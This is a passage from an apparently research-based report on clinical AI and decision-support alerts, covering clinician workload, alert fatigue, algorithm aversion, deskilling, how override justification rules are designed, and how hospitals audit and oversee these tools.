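*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that measured workload or burnout with standard questionnaires. AI scribes, which draft notes from the conversation with the patient, were associated with lower workload and less burnout, though mostly among volunteers who adopted them early. Decision support had mixed results. After one children's emergency department introduced a model that predicts sepsis, staff's average workload score rose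 from 43 to 57. Radiologists using AI on prostate scans took 23.1 minutes per case instead of 15.7, although they didn't rate the work as clearly harder. But in two simulations, decision support reduced clinicians' workload.

Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on decision support as very low, and none of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure the burden of verifying AI output. The contrast with scribes still makes sense, because a scribe takes over a task clinicians already had, while an alert adds one and a justification rule adds another. The review doesn't establish that such a rule causes burnout.

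Newer tools may require clinicians to do more checking. Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected AI agents to take over routine tasks and leave them with more supervising and verifying, but the study did not measure whether this happens. Even a tool meant to save reading time may not help everyone. After clinicians got AI summaries of patients' records, their average chart review time fell by 18 seconds per visit, a difference that could be due to chance, and 6 of 17 clinicians took longer than before.

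### Who does the work?

This work is spread unevenly, so an average understates the load on some clinicians. At Duke, 5 per cent of clinicians saw 41 per cent of the alerts, about 169 each in a month, and doctors in training were overrepresented among them. These clinicians spent about 13 minutes a month on alerts. Giving a 30-second reason for each alert would have taken them almost an hour and a half.

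Other staff could do some of the work. In Khan and Schnipper's *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital complained about having to order antiseptic wipes that a nurse could have ordered. Another said that colleagues already explained some overrides in notes to the pharmacy, but the alert appeared again anyway.

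The people who choose the alerts don't have to answer them. One committee member told Khan and Schnipper that colleagues favoured pop-ups because they didn't trust clinicians to do the right thing. A clinical lead said people always choose a computer solution because changing how staff work is hard. The study had only 22 interviewees, and most of the roughly 440 clinicians invited by email didn't reply, so these views may not be typical. But they suggest why a hospital might underestimate the work a new prompt adds.

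The effort of explaining a refusal seems too small by itself to change a decision that a doctor cares about. At Duke, hospital clinicians took a median of 3.1 seconds to change an order in response to an alert, only four seconds less than to give a typed or menu response. The painkiller trial in Pennsylvania supports this view, since having to enter a reason produced no clear improvement in prescribing. A telephone call takes more effort, and Kentucky's compulsory database searches apparently reduced opioid prescribing partly because they were a nuisance.

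This kind of deterrent most affects clinicians with the least time, so a tired trainee may give up on a justified override that a consultant with a quiet clinic would pursue. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* accepts that making software awkward to use can be a powerful deterrent, but argues that easy-to-use software is more sustainable.

### Can a delay be useful?

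Supporters of the rule can reply that a small delay helps it work, because a doctor who has to stop may notice a mistake. The best evidence comes from attempts to stop doctors entering orders for the wrong patient. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in five New York emergency departments of a box that asked doctors to confirm the patient's identity and could not be closed for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch) and were still about 25 per cent lower two years later.

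Doctors looked at the confirmation box for 4.2 seconds on average, which added about two minutes to a shift. Because wrong-patient orders are rare, preventing one took nearly 1,300 confirmations, or 1.5 hours of doctors' time. The researchers identified these errors by counting orders that a doctor quickly cancelled and re-entered for another patient, so most of them would probably not have reached the patient.

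In a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians, a more demanding check prevented more errors. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports that an alert asking clinicians to verify the patient's identity reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 per cent, while making them re-enter identifying details reduced the odds by 40 per cent. Re-entry took 6.6 seconds, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). That paper also describes a test of a similar step in an emergency department, where observers found that it added 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system. Some clinicians in that test said they had noticed the wrong name before typing anything.

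Doctors can also get this benefit without a delay. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.6 million orders, found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph, which took doctors no extra time. A wrong-patient order is also a slip, which the doctor wants to correct as soon as they see it. Doctors usually override a recommendation on purpose, so a pause is less likely to help them notice a slip.

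Pauses may still help with harder decisions. In the randomised trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an older language model. Those with the model took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5 percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that using it may have given doctors a "time out" to think about the patient. But the advantage was still 5.4 points after they adjusted for time, so the extra minutes seem to explain only about a sixth of the original advantage. The researchers propose adding a group of doctors prompted to pause and reconsider without AI.

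The same comparison would help test a justification rule. Researchers could let one group of clinicians override the AI with a click, make a second group wait as long as it usually takes to write a reason, and require a third group to write one. Reviewers who didn't know the groups would then judge which overrides were right. If waiting prevented as many wrong overrides as writing did, hospitals could drop the reason box. If writing prevented right and wrong overrides at the same rate, it would be deterring clinicians from overriding without making them more selective. The software's logs could also show whether clinicians looked at the chart again before answering, which would be better evidence of reflection than how long the box stayed open.

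## Does being made to comply change trust in the next system?

Hospitals often replace their software, and a rule that raises compliance with one tool would not be worthwhile if it made clinicians suspicious of a better one. Software logs can't show how clinicians will treat the hospital's next system.

No published study appears to have followed clinicians from a system they had to obey to a later one. Any answer must be inferred, mostly from records of fixed-rule alerts and experiments in which students and online volunteers made forecasts. That evidence suggests people forced to use an algorithm will keep using it but be less willing to let it decide alone.

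### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is a belief that the software will help when the right answer is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the software's advice. Compliance is acting on the advice because a rule requires it or makes it hard to refuse. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. A doctor who cancels the back-pain patient's MRI may believe the software or may think it is wrong but not want to write a reason, and the order log shows the same cancellation in both cases.

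Suppose clinicians follow 60 of every 100 recommendations when use is voluntary, and 90 after the hospital requires them to justify not following one. The increase of 30 measures the pressure the rule exerts. The figure could reach 90 whether clinicians' trust rose, fell or stayed the same.

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it or watching what they do. Under a mandate, behaviour is a poor guide to trust. A hospital can ask staff instead, but they may not answer their employer candidly. It can also lift the rule for a while and see what staff do, as researchers did with the antibiotic prompts.

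### Do poor alerts teach clinicians to dismiss good ones?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they are exposed to it. A new system with fewer alerts should help overloaded clinicians, but desensitised ones may keep dismissing alerts out of habit.

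The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. Their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccines and screening, and 326,000 warnings about allergies and drug combinations. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of the reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

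Time alone made little difference. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one drew a good response at first and then a weaker one. It recommended flu vaccines for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

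Clinicians who received more drug warnings were more willing to accept reminders, with each extra warning per visit associated with a 91 per cent higher acceptance rate. Ancker and colleagues hadn't expected this and suspect that a hidden difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take, explains it. The result doesn't show that drug warnings make clinicians more receptive, but it also doesn't support the fear, raised in the review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, that fatigue may spread from one type of alert to another.

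Over longer periods, override rates rose slowly. According to the same review, doctors at two large academic medical centres already overrode 83.3 per cent of drug allergy alerts in 2004, and the rate was 87.6 per cent in 2013. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, examined 342,338 opioid alerts and found that the override rate had reached 89.7 per cent by 2013. Of the recorded reactions, 38.2 per cent were problems such as an upset stomach, which aren't true allergies, so doctors may have been right to override more.

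*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) covers 993 doctors and 2.7 million drug alerts over 18 months, after a Seoul hospital launched a new record system. Alerts appeared beside the order, and doctors could carry on without responding. They overrode 61.9 per cent of alerts overall, and the rate was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It rose most among doctors who received the most alerts. The number of alerts also increased after the first year, so either overload or desensitisation could explain the rise in overrides. Alerts can therefore lose their effect even when doctors are not made to respond to them.

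Reducing the number of alerts may not restore attention as much as the figures suggest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after it removed irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this far without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If they had overridden 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital then removed 50 of those 93, they would be overriding 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 per cent.

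### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In the largest, 1,036 online volunteers predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions with about half the error. First, some participants watched the model perform, some made practice predictions, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's next prediction or their own would determine their bonus. The numbers are in the reanalysis *Reproducing the original findings*.

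| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Only their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Only the model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Overall, 57 per cent of those who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43 per cent of those who had. Of the 255 who saw both sets of results, 230 saw the model outperform them. Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but did not clearly lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own larger ones.

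In another of the experiments, participants chose between the model and a stranger. They seemed more willing to bet on the model than participants choosing between it and their own judgement, though this compares separate experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people the algorithm threatens to replace, and doctors could well be among them.

These participants learned the right answer immediately, whereas doctors get lopsided feedback. A doctor who overrides a false allergy alert soon sees that the patient is fine, but one who follows a correct alert never sees the reaction it prevented. Doctors may therefore notice an algorithm's mistakes more than its successes, and requiring them to write about each mistake could make the mistakes even more memorable.

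In the experiments, people also had to decide whether to keep using the same model. Clinicians might judge a new system from another company on its own merits, or they might expect it to be like the old one. With language models, a supplier can also replace the model but keep the product's name, and clinicians may judge the new version by the old one's errors.

### Adjustable advice and forced advice

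The same researchers then tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its forecasts. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 participants predicted high school students' scores on a mathematics test and could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to take its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent used it. The share was 76 per cent among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could overrule half the forecasts.

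Even slight control over a model's forecasts made people more likely to choose it. In a second experiment, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, 68 per cent when they could change them by up to 2 percentiles, and 71 per cent when they could change them by up to 5 or 10.

The third experiment comes closest to testing compulsion. In it, 818 online volunteers made ten forecasts using a model. Half had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, and the rest could adjust them, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. After learning how well they had done, everyone chose a method for ten more forecasts. Only 12 per cent of the forced group chose to use the model alone, compared with 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts. The forced group had also been less satisfied with the process.

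But more than 80 per cent in every group still chose to use the model in some way, and most wanted to combine it with their own judgement. So compulsion didn't stop people using the model, though it made them less willing to use it without a say in the forecasts. This reluctance may be partly an artefact, because the forced group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so hadn't seen how inaccurate theirs would be.

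Compulsion also had a benefit in the first round, when the forced group's forecasts were more accurate than those of people who could adjust the model freely. The students' data contained nothing that the model didn't already use, so participants had little to add. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Doctors may have such information because they can examine the patient.

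A full block on overriding the AI resembles the forced condition in these experiments. A justification rule is harder to compare, because no participant had to explain an adjustment. The form of the advice also matters, since a doctor either orders an MRI or doesn't, but can accept part of a language model's treatment plan.

### How well has algorithm aversion held up?

Later studies have not always found algorithm aversion. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* describes an experiment designed to make aversion as likely as possible, but participants preferred the algorithm's advice, a pattern called algorithm appreciation. The two results may be compatible, because people who receive advice can combine it with their own view, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiments made them choose one or the other.

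Researchers also define algorithm aversion differently. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some count a refusal as aversion only if the algorithm is recognisably better, while others count any basic disapproval of it. A doctor who rejects a poor alert would be averse only under the looser definition.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis covering 76,142 participants, found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by 0.21 of a standard deviation, and that this depended strongly on the context. If responses follow a bell curve, a person dealing with AI would respond less favourably than one dealing with the alternative about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Attempts to reduce aversion have had a similarly small effect, averaging 0.23 across the 32 experiments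 in *Interaction Context is Key* (2025).

Doctors also reject good advice from predictive models. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* is a study of software that helps doctors examine the oesophagus for Barrett's disease, which can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct advice in nearly 16 per cent of cases, and experienced examiners were more reluctant to trust the software. Algorithm aversion could explain their reluctance, but experts also have more reason to be confident in their own judgement, and they may have doubted the software without ever having seen it fail.

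### Does compulsion cause resentment?

Studies of compulsory health software rarely measure resentment. Chiu and Ku (2015, *Moderating Effects of Voluntariness on the Actual Use of Electronic Health Records*) surveyed 93 physiotherapists in Hong Kong hospitals. All of them could type progress notes into a new electronic record or keep using paper, and only eight used the electronic version for about half their cases or more. Registering attendance in the same record was compulsory for 57 of them.

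Even the compulsory part left some choice, because physiotherapists could scan the forms themselves or hand them to a clerk. Those who did their own scanning found the system easier to use. For the optional notes, support from the organisation mattered most. A manager could not have learned what the physiotherapists thought of the system from seeing that every form had been scanned.

If being forced to comply makes people resentful, the 57 might have been less willing than their colleagues to try the optional notes. The survey included only eight regular users in total, too few to test that. It also concerned record-keeping, and being told to scan a form is much less intrusive than being told how to treat a patient.

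Doctors have reasons to resent software that judges their decisions. *Exploring critical factors influencing physicians' acceptance of mobile electronic medical records*, a study from Taiwan, cites earlier work in which doctors disliked others being able to see how they cared for patients and thought this let managers review their performance. A rule that puts doctors' reasons in the chart makes both possible. But clinicians often resist new systems anyway, so if a hospital's staff disliked its second system, the hospital couldn't assume that the rule attached to the first was the cause.

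### When following the software becomes a habit

Clinicians could instead become so used to following an algorithm that their own skills decline. They would then depend on the next system whether or not they trusted it, and be worse at noticing its errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. From then on, doctors used the software or worked without it depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

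Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall can't be put down to beginners who had never learned to work without help.

Critics pointed out that other things had changed too. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, also below the original 28.4 per cent, although trials have generally found that such software increases detection. Either the doctors' skills had fallen so far that the software couldn't make up the difference, or the patients or working conditions had changed.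 The second explanation seems at least as likely after only three months.

The doctors were also free to ignore the highlighted areas, so the study concerns exposure to a predictive model, not an obligation to follow it. A justification rule might worsen any loss of skill by discouraging doctors from acting on their own judgement, or reduce it by making them practise that judgement when they write their reasons. But compliance doesn't always become a habit, since many doctors in the antibiotic trial went back to prescribing once the prompts stopped.

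### Clinicians who feel watched

Clinicians may distrust a new system because of how their employer used the old one. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65 per cent of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. The call-centre nurses who spoke to The Markup complained that surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality.

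Nurse.org, a website for nurses, asked directly about trust in its 2026 survey. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports that 22 per cent trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39 per cent were unsure. Only 19 per cent thought nurses had a real say in choosing and introducing these tools, while 40 per cent said they had no meaningful input. Nurses who are unhappy at work may be more likely to answer such surveys, and neither result shows that monitoring or exclusion from decisions caused the distrust.

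The survey also didn't separate nurses who had to follow the software from those who could ignore it. If only about a fifth of nurses trust these tools to begin with, a hospital that first measures trust after introducing a justification rule could easily blame the rule for distrust that was already there.

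## Which design choices separate a useful rule from paperwork?

Some of the distrust and wasted effort that clinicians report comes from how hospitals set up their software. A hospital that requires clinicians to explain why they didn't follow a recommendation must decide which recommendations the rule covers, what the reason box looks like, who reads the entries and when the rule ends. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from alerts triggered by fixed rules rather than by AI, and it shows more clearly which designs fail than which succeed.

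### Which recommendations should need a reason?

If the rule covers every alert, many of the explanations clinicians write will be for overriding the same few bad alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts over six months at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system, and found that eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. An expert panel discussed eight of the eleven, and its main concern about four was that they existed to satisfy regulations. A hospital may be unable to remove such alerts, but it can exempt them from the rule.

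A useful rule can't rely on the software's own labels to identify the important alerts. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, a hospital pharmacy team found 56.0 per cent of alerts labelled "critical" irrelevant, compared with 75.8 per cent of the rest.

No single level of accuracy makes an algorithm good enough for a justification rule, because the net benefit also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The hospital still has to measure accuracy on its own patients. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of patients who have a dangerous infection and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't.

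| Invented ward | Infected patients per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| General medicine | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The model distinguishes between patients equally well on both wards, but on the general ward, a justification rule would mostly make clinicians explain correct decisions to reject its recommendations.

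Hospitals can test an alert before clinicians see it. A clinical lead at Brigham and Women's Hospital told Khan and Schnipper that new alerts first run silently for a few weeks, sometimes up to a month. The silent run shows how often an alert would appear, but someone still has to read charts to find out whether it would have been right. An information systems worker there said an alert already in use is "really good" if clinicians accept it even 20 per cent of the time. Under a justification rule, clinicians would have to give a reason for rejecting such an alert four times out of five.

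Better alert design may achieve what the rule is meant to achieve. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised comparison of a carefully designed alert about beta blockers with a commercial one. Clinicians did something other than dismiss the alert outright in 66 of 106 cases with the designed version (62 per cent) and 17 of 59 with the commercial one (29 per cent). They prescribed the drug after 15 of the designed alerts and none of the commercial ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital should improve a weak alert before making clinicians justify ignoring it.

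Timing is one of these design choices. The alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease studied in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart and wouldn't close without a response. The doctor hadn't yet examined the patient, so there was little to base a reason on. The software calls its alerts best practice advisories, or BPAs, and one doctor wrote in the comment box, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

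### A menu or an empty box?

Menus of reasons are quick to use and produce answers that are easy to count, but clinicians can choose an option that explains nothing. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides of drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where the software offered eleven reasons. Clinicians chose none of them for 37.7 per cent of overrides. For another 43.3 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert. They typed something for fewer than one override in 200, and 68 per cent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

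The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has funded work to improve the menus of reasons that clinicians choose from when they override a recommendation. In 2024, Boxwala and colleagues published a classification of override reasons for AHRQ. *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) turned it into wording that software could display. The classification has six groups, divided into 28 narrower categories.

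| Why the person declined the advice | Categories | Example of suggested wording | What a hospital might do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't apply to this patient | 6 | "Already performed" | Look for missing data |
| It came at the wrong time or to the wrong person | 4 | "Not my role" | Move or redirect the alert |
| They doubt the evidence | 4 | "Outdated evidence" | Review the rule |
| They are worried about the effect on the patient's health | 4 | "Risks outweigh benefits" | Ask a clinician to review the case |
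| The patient doesn't want it | 4 | "Patient prefers alternative" | Usually nothing |
| It isn't practical | 6 | "Too expensive for patient" | Help with the obstacle |

The last column, which is not part of the classification, shows why the groups are useful. A hospital that sees only "override" can't tell whether the reason was a software fault or that the patient couldn't afford the drug.

To build the classification, Boxwala and colleagues collected override reasons from 30 articles and 150 more reasons from three health systems and three software companies. Eight team members tested the draft categories by sorting the reasons into them. The team also interviewed four experts, revised the categories and interviewed six more people, including clinicians and patient representatives. Finally, it classified comments from a separate study and clarified the categories where team members disagreed.

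This is a reasonable way to check that the list covers most reasons, but it doesn't show that clinicians would choose accurately from it in a busy clinic. The team describes its validation as limited and mainly qualitative, and as of June 2025 nobody had tried the categories in a working hospital. All the articles were about software for clinicians, so the team inferred most of the patients' reasons from interviews and research on why people decline medical advice.

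For the 2025 report, four informants reviewed the suggested wording and wanted reasons that were short, specific and unambiguous. They also wanted respectful language, because patients can increasingly read their own records. However, the coding method the report recommends would lose some of the specific detail. If the screen showed "Contraindication: gastrointestinal bleeding", analysts would receive only the general code for a contraindication, so they could not tell what the software had missed.

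None of these studies tested a menu of reasons against a free-text box for the same alert. A short menu with a box for details is a sensible compromise, because menu choices can be counted and typed comments have exposed broken rules that a menu would have hidden. Doctors also shouldn't be able to avoid giving a reason by choosing another option. The kidney disease alert required a reason from doctors who overrode it, but not from those who clicked "remind me next visit". They chose that option for 182 of 1,243 alerts, sometimes at visit after visit.

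### Will anyone read the reasons and reply?

A few of the 2025 informants thought people would choose a reason more carefully if they believed somebody would act on it, and might just pick the first option if they thought their answers were going into a "black box". Boxwala and colleagues acknowledge that this was speculation by a handful of people, but it would explain the Saudi results. The report advises against asking for reasons where the hospital has no good use for them.

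At Brigham and Women's, a clinical lead told Khan and Schnipper that clinicians could report problems only in the alert's comment section, where the comments were mostly "very angry". A reply to a comment could be a short message saying that the software team has fixed the fault or explaining why the alert will stay. No trial in this report tested whether replies improve the reasons clinicians give, but replies would at least show clinicians that somebody reads those reasons.

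The volume of comments is manageable. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, counted 85,886 comments on alerts in a year at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, or about 235 a day. At ten seconds each, one person could read a day's comments in about 40 minutes. A language model could help group them. Five experts rated summaries of the comments on eight alerts without knowing who or what had written each one. They found GPT-4's summaries about as clear and accurate as those by two physicians, and more complete. But a summary can omit the one comment that reveals a dangerous fault, so a person should still be able to see the originals.

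### Urgent care and expiry dates

Urgent care needs an exemption because an obstacle can delay treatment, as the Pennsylvania warfarin block showed. But staff may also use the exemption for convenience. Many hospitals keep drugs in automated cabinets and let nurses take some in an emergency before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent use of this override for drugs that weren't urgent. The causes included queues and confusion about what the rules allowed. A hospital could let every urgent order through at once and ask for the reason later in the shift, though the delay would also make it easier to write a reason that sounds better than the original one.

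Whether the rule should expire is harder to decide. The antibiotic prompts lost most of their effect within a year of ending. But *Persistence of Social Norms Feedback on Postsurgery Opioid Prescribing Behavior* reports that feedback comparing surgical teams with their peers had almost the same effect a year after it stopped. Feedback may therefore work even if it is temporary, while a justification prompt seems to need to stay on.

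An automatic end date could thus remove a useful rule, but without any date, bad rules stay in force. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply around the time the hospital ended universal masking. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic, but hospital practice had changed. Mayo expects a report on each new alert within three months, whereas an information systems worker at Brigham and Women's admitted that staff had "slacked a bit" on reviewing theirs.

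It is better for the rule to lapse on a set date unless an audit shows that it still helps. If the rule covers a predictive or language model, a new version of the model should also trigger a review, since the old results may not apply to it.

### What the 2026 proposals add

Two American groups published proposals in 2026 for overseeing AI in healthcare. Both cover decisions a hospital would have to make before introducing a justification rule, though neither recommends one. AMIA's proposed positions describe four "loops" in which people should have influence: designing a tool, using it with patients, approving it, and monitoring it afterwards. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy and colleagues at Duke's hospital system, draws on an expert workshop and interviews and gives more practical detail about who should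 do what.

| Proposal | AMIA | Joyce and colleagues | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't rely only on a clinician's check | Yes | Yes | Experiments in which people accepted wrong advice |
| Validate the tool, then monitor it | Yes | Yes, ideally on local patients | Studies that found many faulty alerts, but no proof that monitoring reduces harm |
| Supervise riskier tools more closely | Yes | Yes | Reasoning |
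| Have people, not only another AI, review documentation | Yes | Not specified | Reasoning |
| Plan how to switch the tool off safely | Not specified | Yes | Reasoning |
| Mark safety reports that involve AI | Not specified | Yes | Duke's hospitals do this, but the paper gives no results |
| Measure the documentation burden | Yes | Not specified | A request for evidence |

The two groups agree on more than they dispute, and differ mainly in whom they address. AMIA writes mostly for federal policymakers and wants consistent national law. Joyce and colleagues write mostly for hospitals. They advise hospitals to name a person responsible for each tool and to keep the team that checks a tool separate from the team that installs it. They also want lawmakers to consider liability protections for hospitals that share safety information. Such protections might encourage hospitals to be more open,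 but the paper gives no evidence of how much.

AMIA's request for research on workload is as important as its firmer recommendations. Its policy forum announcement, *Human Judgment in the Age of Clinical AI*, lists among its open questions where AI removes human work and where it shifts that work to "a new supervisory layer". Requiring clinicians to document why they did not follow an AI recommendation is part of such a layer.

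### Check agreement as well as disagreement

A hospital that audits only the overrides will never find the patients who were harmed because a clinician obeyed the software.

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* shows how much an audit of overrides alone can miss. A language model warned pharmacists about 77 prescriptions. They accepted 66 of the warnings, five of which were wrong by the study's reference standard, and overrode 11, ten of them correctly. An audit of only the overrides would have found one of the pharmacists' six mistakes and might have led a manager to tell them to trust the model more. The count is uncertain because an expert panel later judged that three prescriptions the reference standard had passed were faulty, and some of the five warnings may have been about those.

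People can accept wrong advice much more often than that. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with written cases, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted 374 of 748 incorrect AI recommendations. With real patients, the kidney disease alert's suggested drug orders were ticked in advance, and doctors apparently signed four by mistake. The researchers learned of these orders from the messages of patients asking about drugs they weren't taking.

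A clinician who accepts a wrong AI recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw the AI's suggestions with doctors for whom it ran hidden in the background. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9 per cent), and doctors who didn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40.4 per cent). The difference could be due to chance, and most of the matching errors would probably have happened without the AI.

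A hospital should audit a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides. If reviewers check 100 and find none wrong, the true error rate is probably below 3 per cent, which may be reassuring for a vaccine reminder but not for a chemotherapy dose. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), on using AI to judge other clinical AI, also recommends sampling cases that raised no alert, since software can miss cases it should flag. It advises hiding the AI judge's verdict from the auditors. The review procedure in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) lets clinicians write their own correction before they see one drafted by a model. Both precautions stop reviewers from simply agreeing with the software, as the original clinician may have done.

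The hospital must also keep the data needed to judge whether an alert improved an order. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot of alerts about blood thinners in which the record didn't keep the original order when a doctor changed it after an alert. The researchers couldn't check whether the first order had been a mistake or whether the alert had led the doctor to replace a good prescription with a worse one.

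### Keep learning separate from discipline

Clinicians are unlikely to give frank reasons for rejecting an AI recommendation if those reasons could get them fired, and laws against retaliation don't yet fully protect them. A hospital can reduce the risk by giving the software team the reasons without the clinicians' names and barring managers from using those reasons in performance reviews.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly uses one process to find ways to improve the system, such as retraining a model, redesigning an alert or suspending the tool, and another to check compliance with formal requirements. Results from the first process still go to the second, so the framework separates the two purposes more than it separates the information.

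One objection is that hospitals must be able to trace serious misconduct. A doctor who repeatedly invents test results to get past an alert endangers patients, and a hospital that has deleted the doctor's name can't stop them. Joyce and colleagues advise retraining staff who misuse AI tools and removing access for serious misuse. Both steps require knowing who the staff are.

This objection rules out full anonymity but not separation. An investigation that starts with a complaint or an injured patient can still identify the clinician from the patient's chart and the software's log. A pattern that appears only in the learning file, such as one user whose entries repeatedly contradict the laboratory, is harder to handle. The hospital could let someone outside the clinician's line of management restore the name in such cases, under written criteria covering deliberate falsification or serious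 danger to patients. An ordinary poor decision or a high override rate wouldn't qualify. The hospital should tell staff about this exception in advance, and it can't promise to keep records from a court.

Separation hides individual override rates from managers, so they can't use those rates for coaching, which may have helped at Penda's clinics. None of these sources tested whether separation makes clinicians more candid.

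### A trial that would answer the main question

The kidney disease study came close to directly testing a rule like this. Doctors had to accept the recommendation, postpone it or give a reason for refusing it, and patients' average blood pressure fell more than under usual care. But doctors in the comparison group saw no alert, so the trial couldn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having to explain a refusal.

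A better trial would show recommendations from the same predictive model in every ward, and train clinicians and give them feedback in the same way. It would randomly assign each ward to one of three policies. Clinicians would either use the recommendations voluntarily, write a reason only when they disagree, or write a reason whether they agree or disagree.

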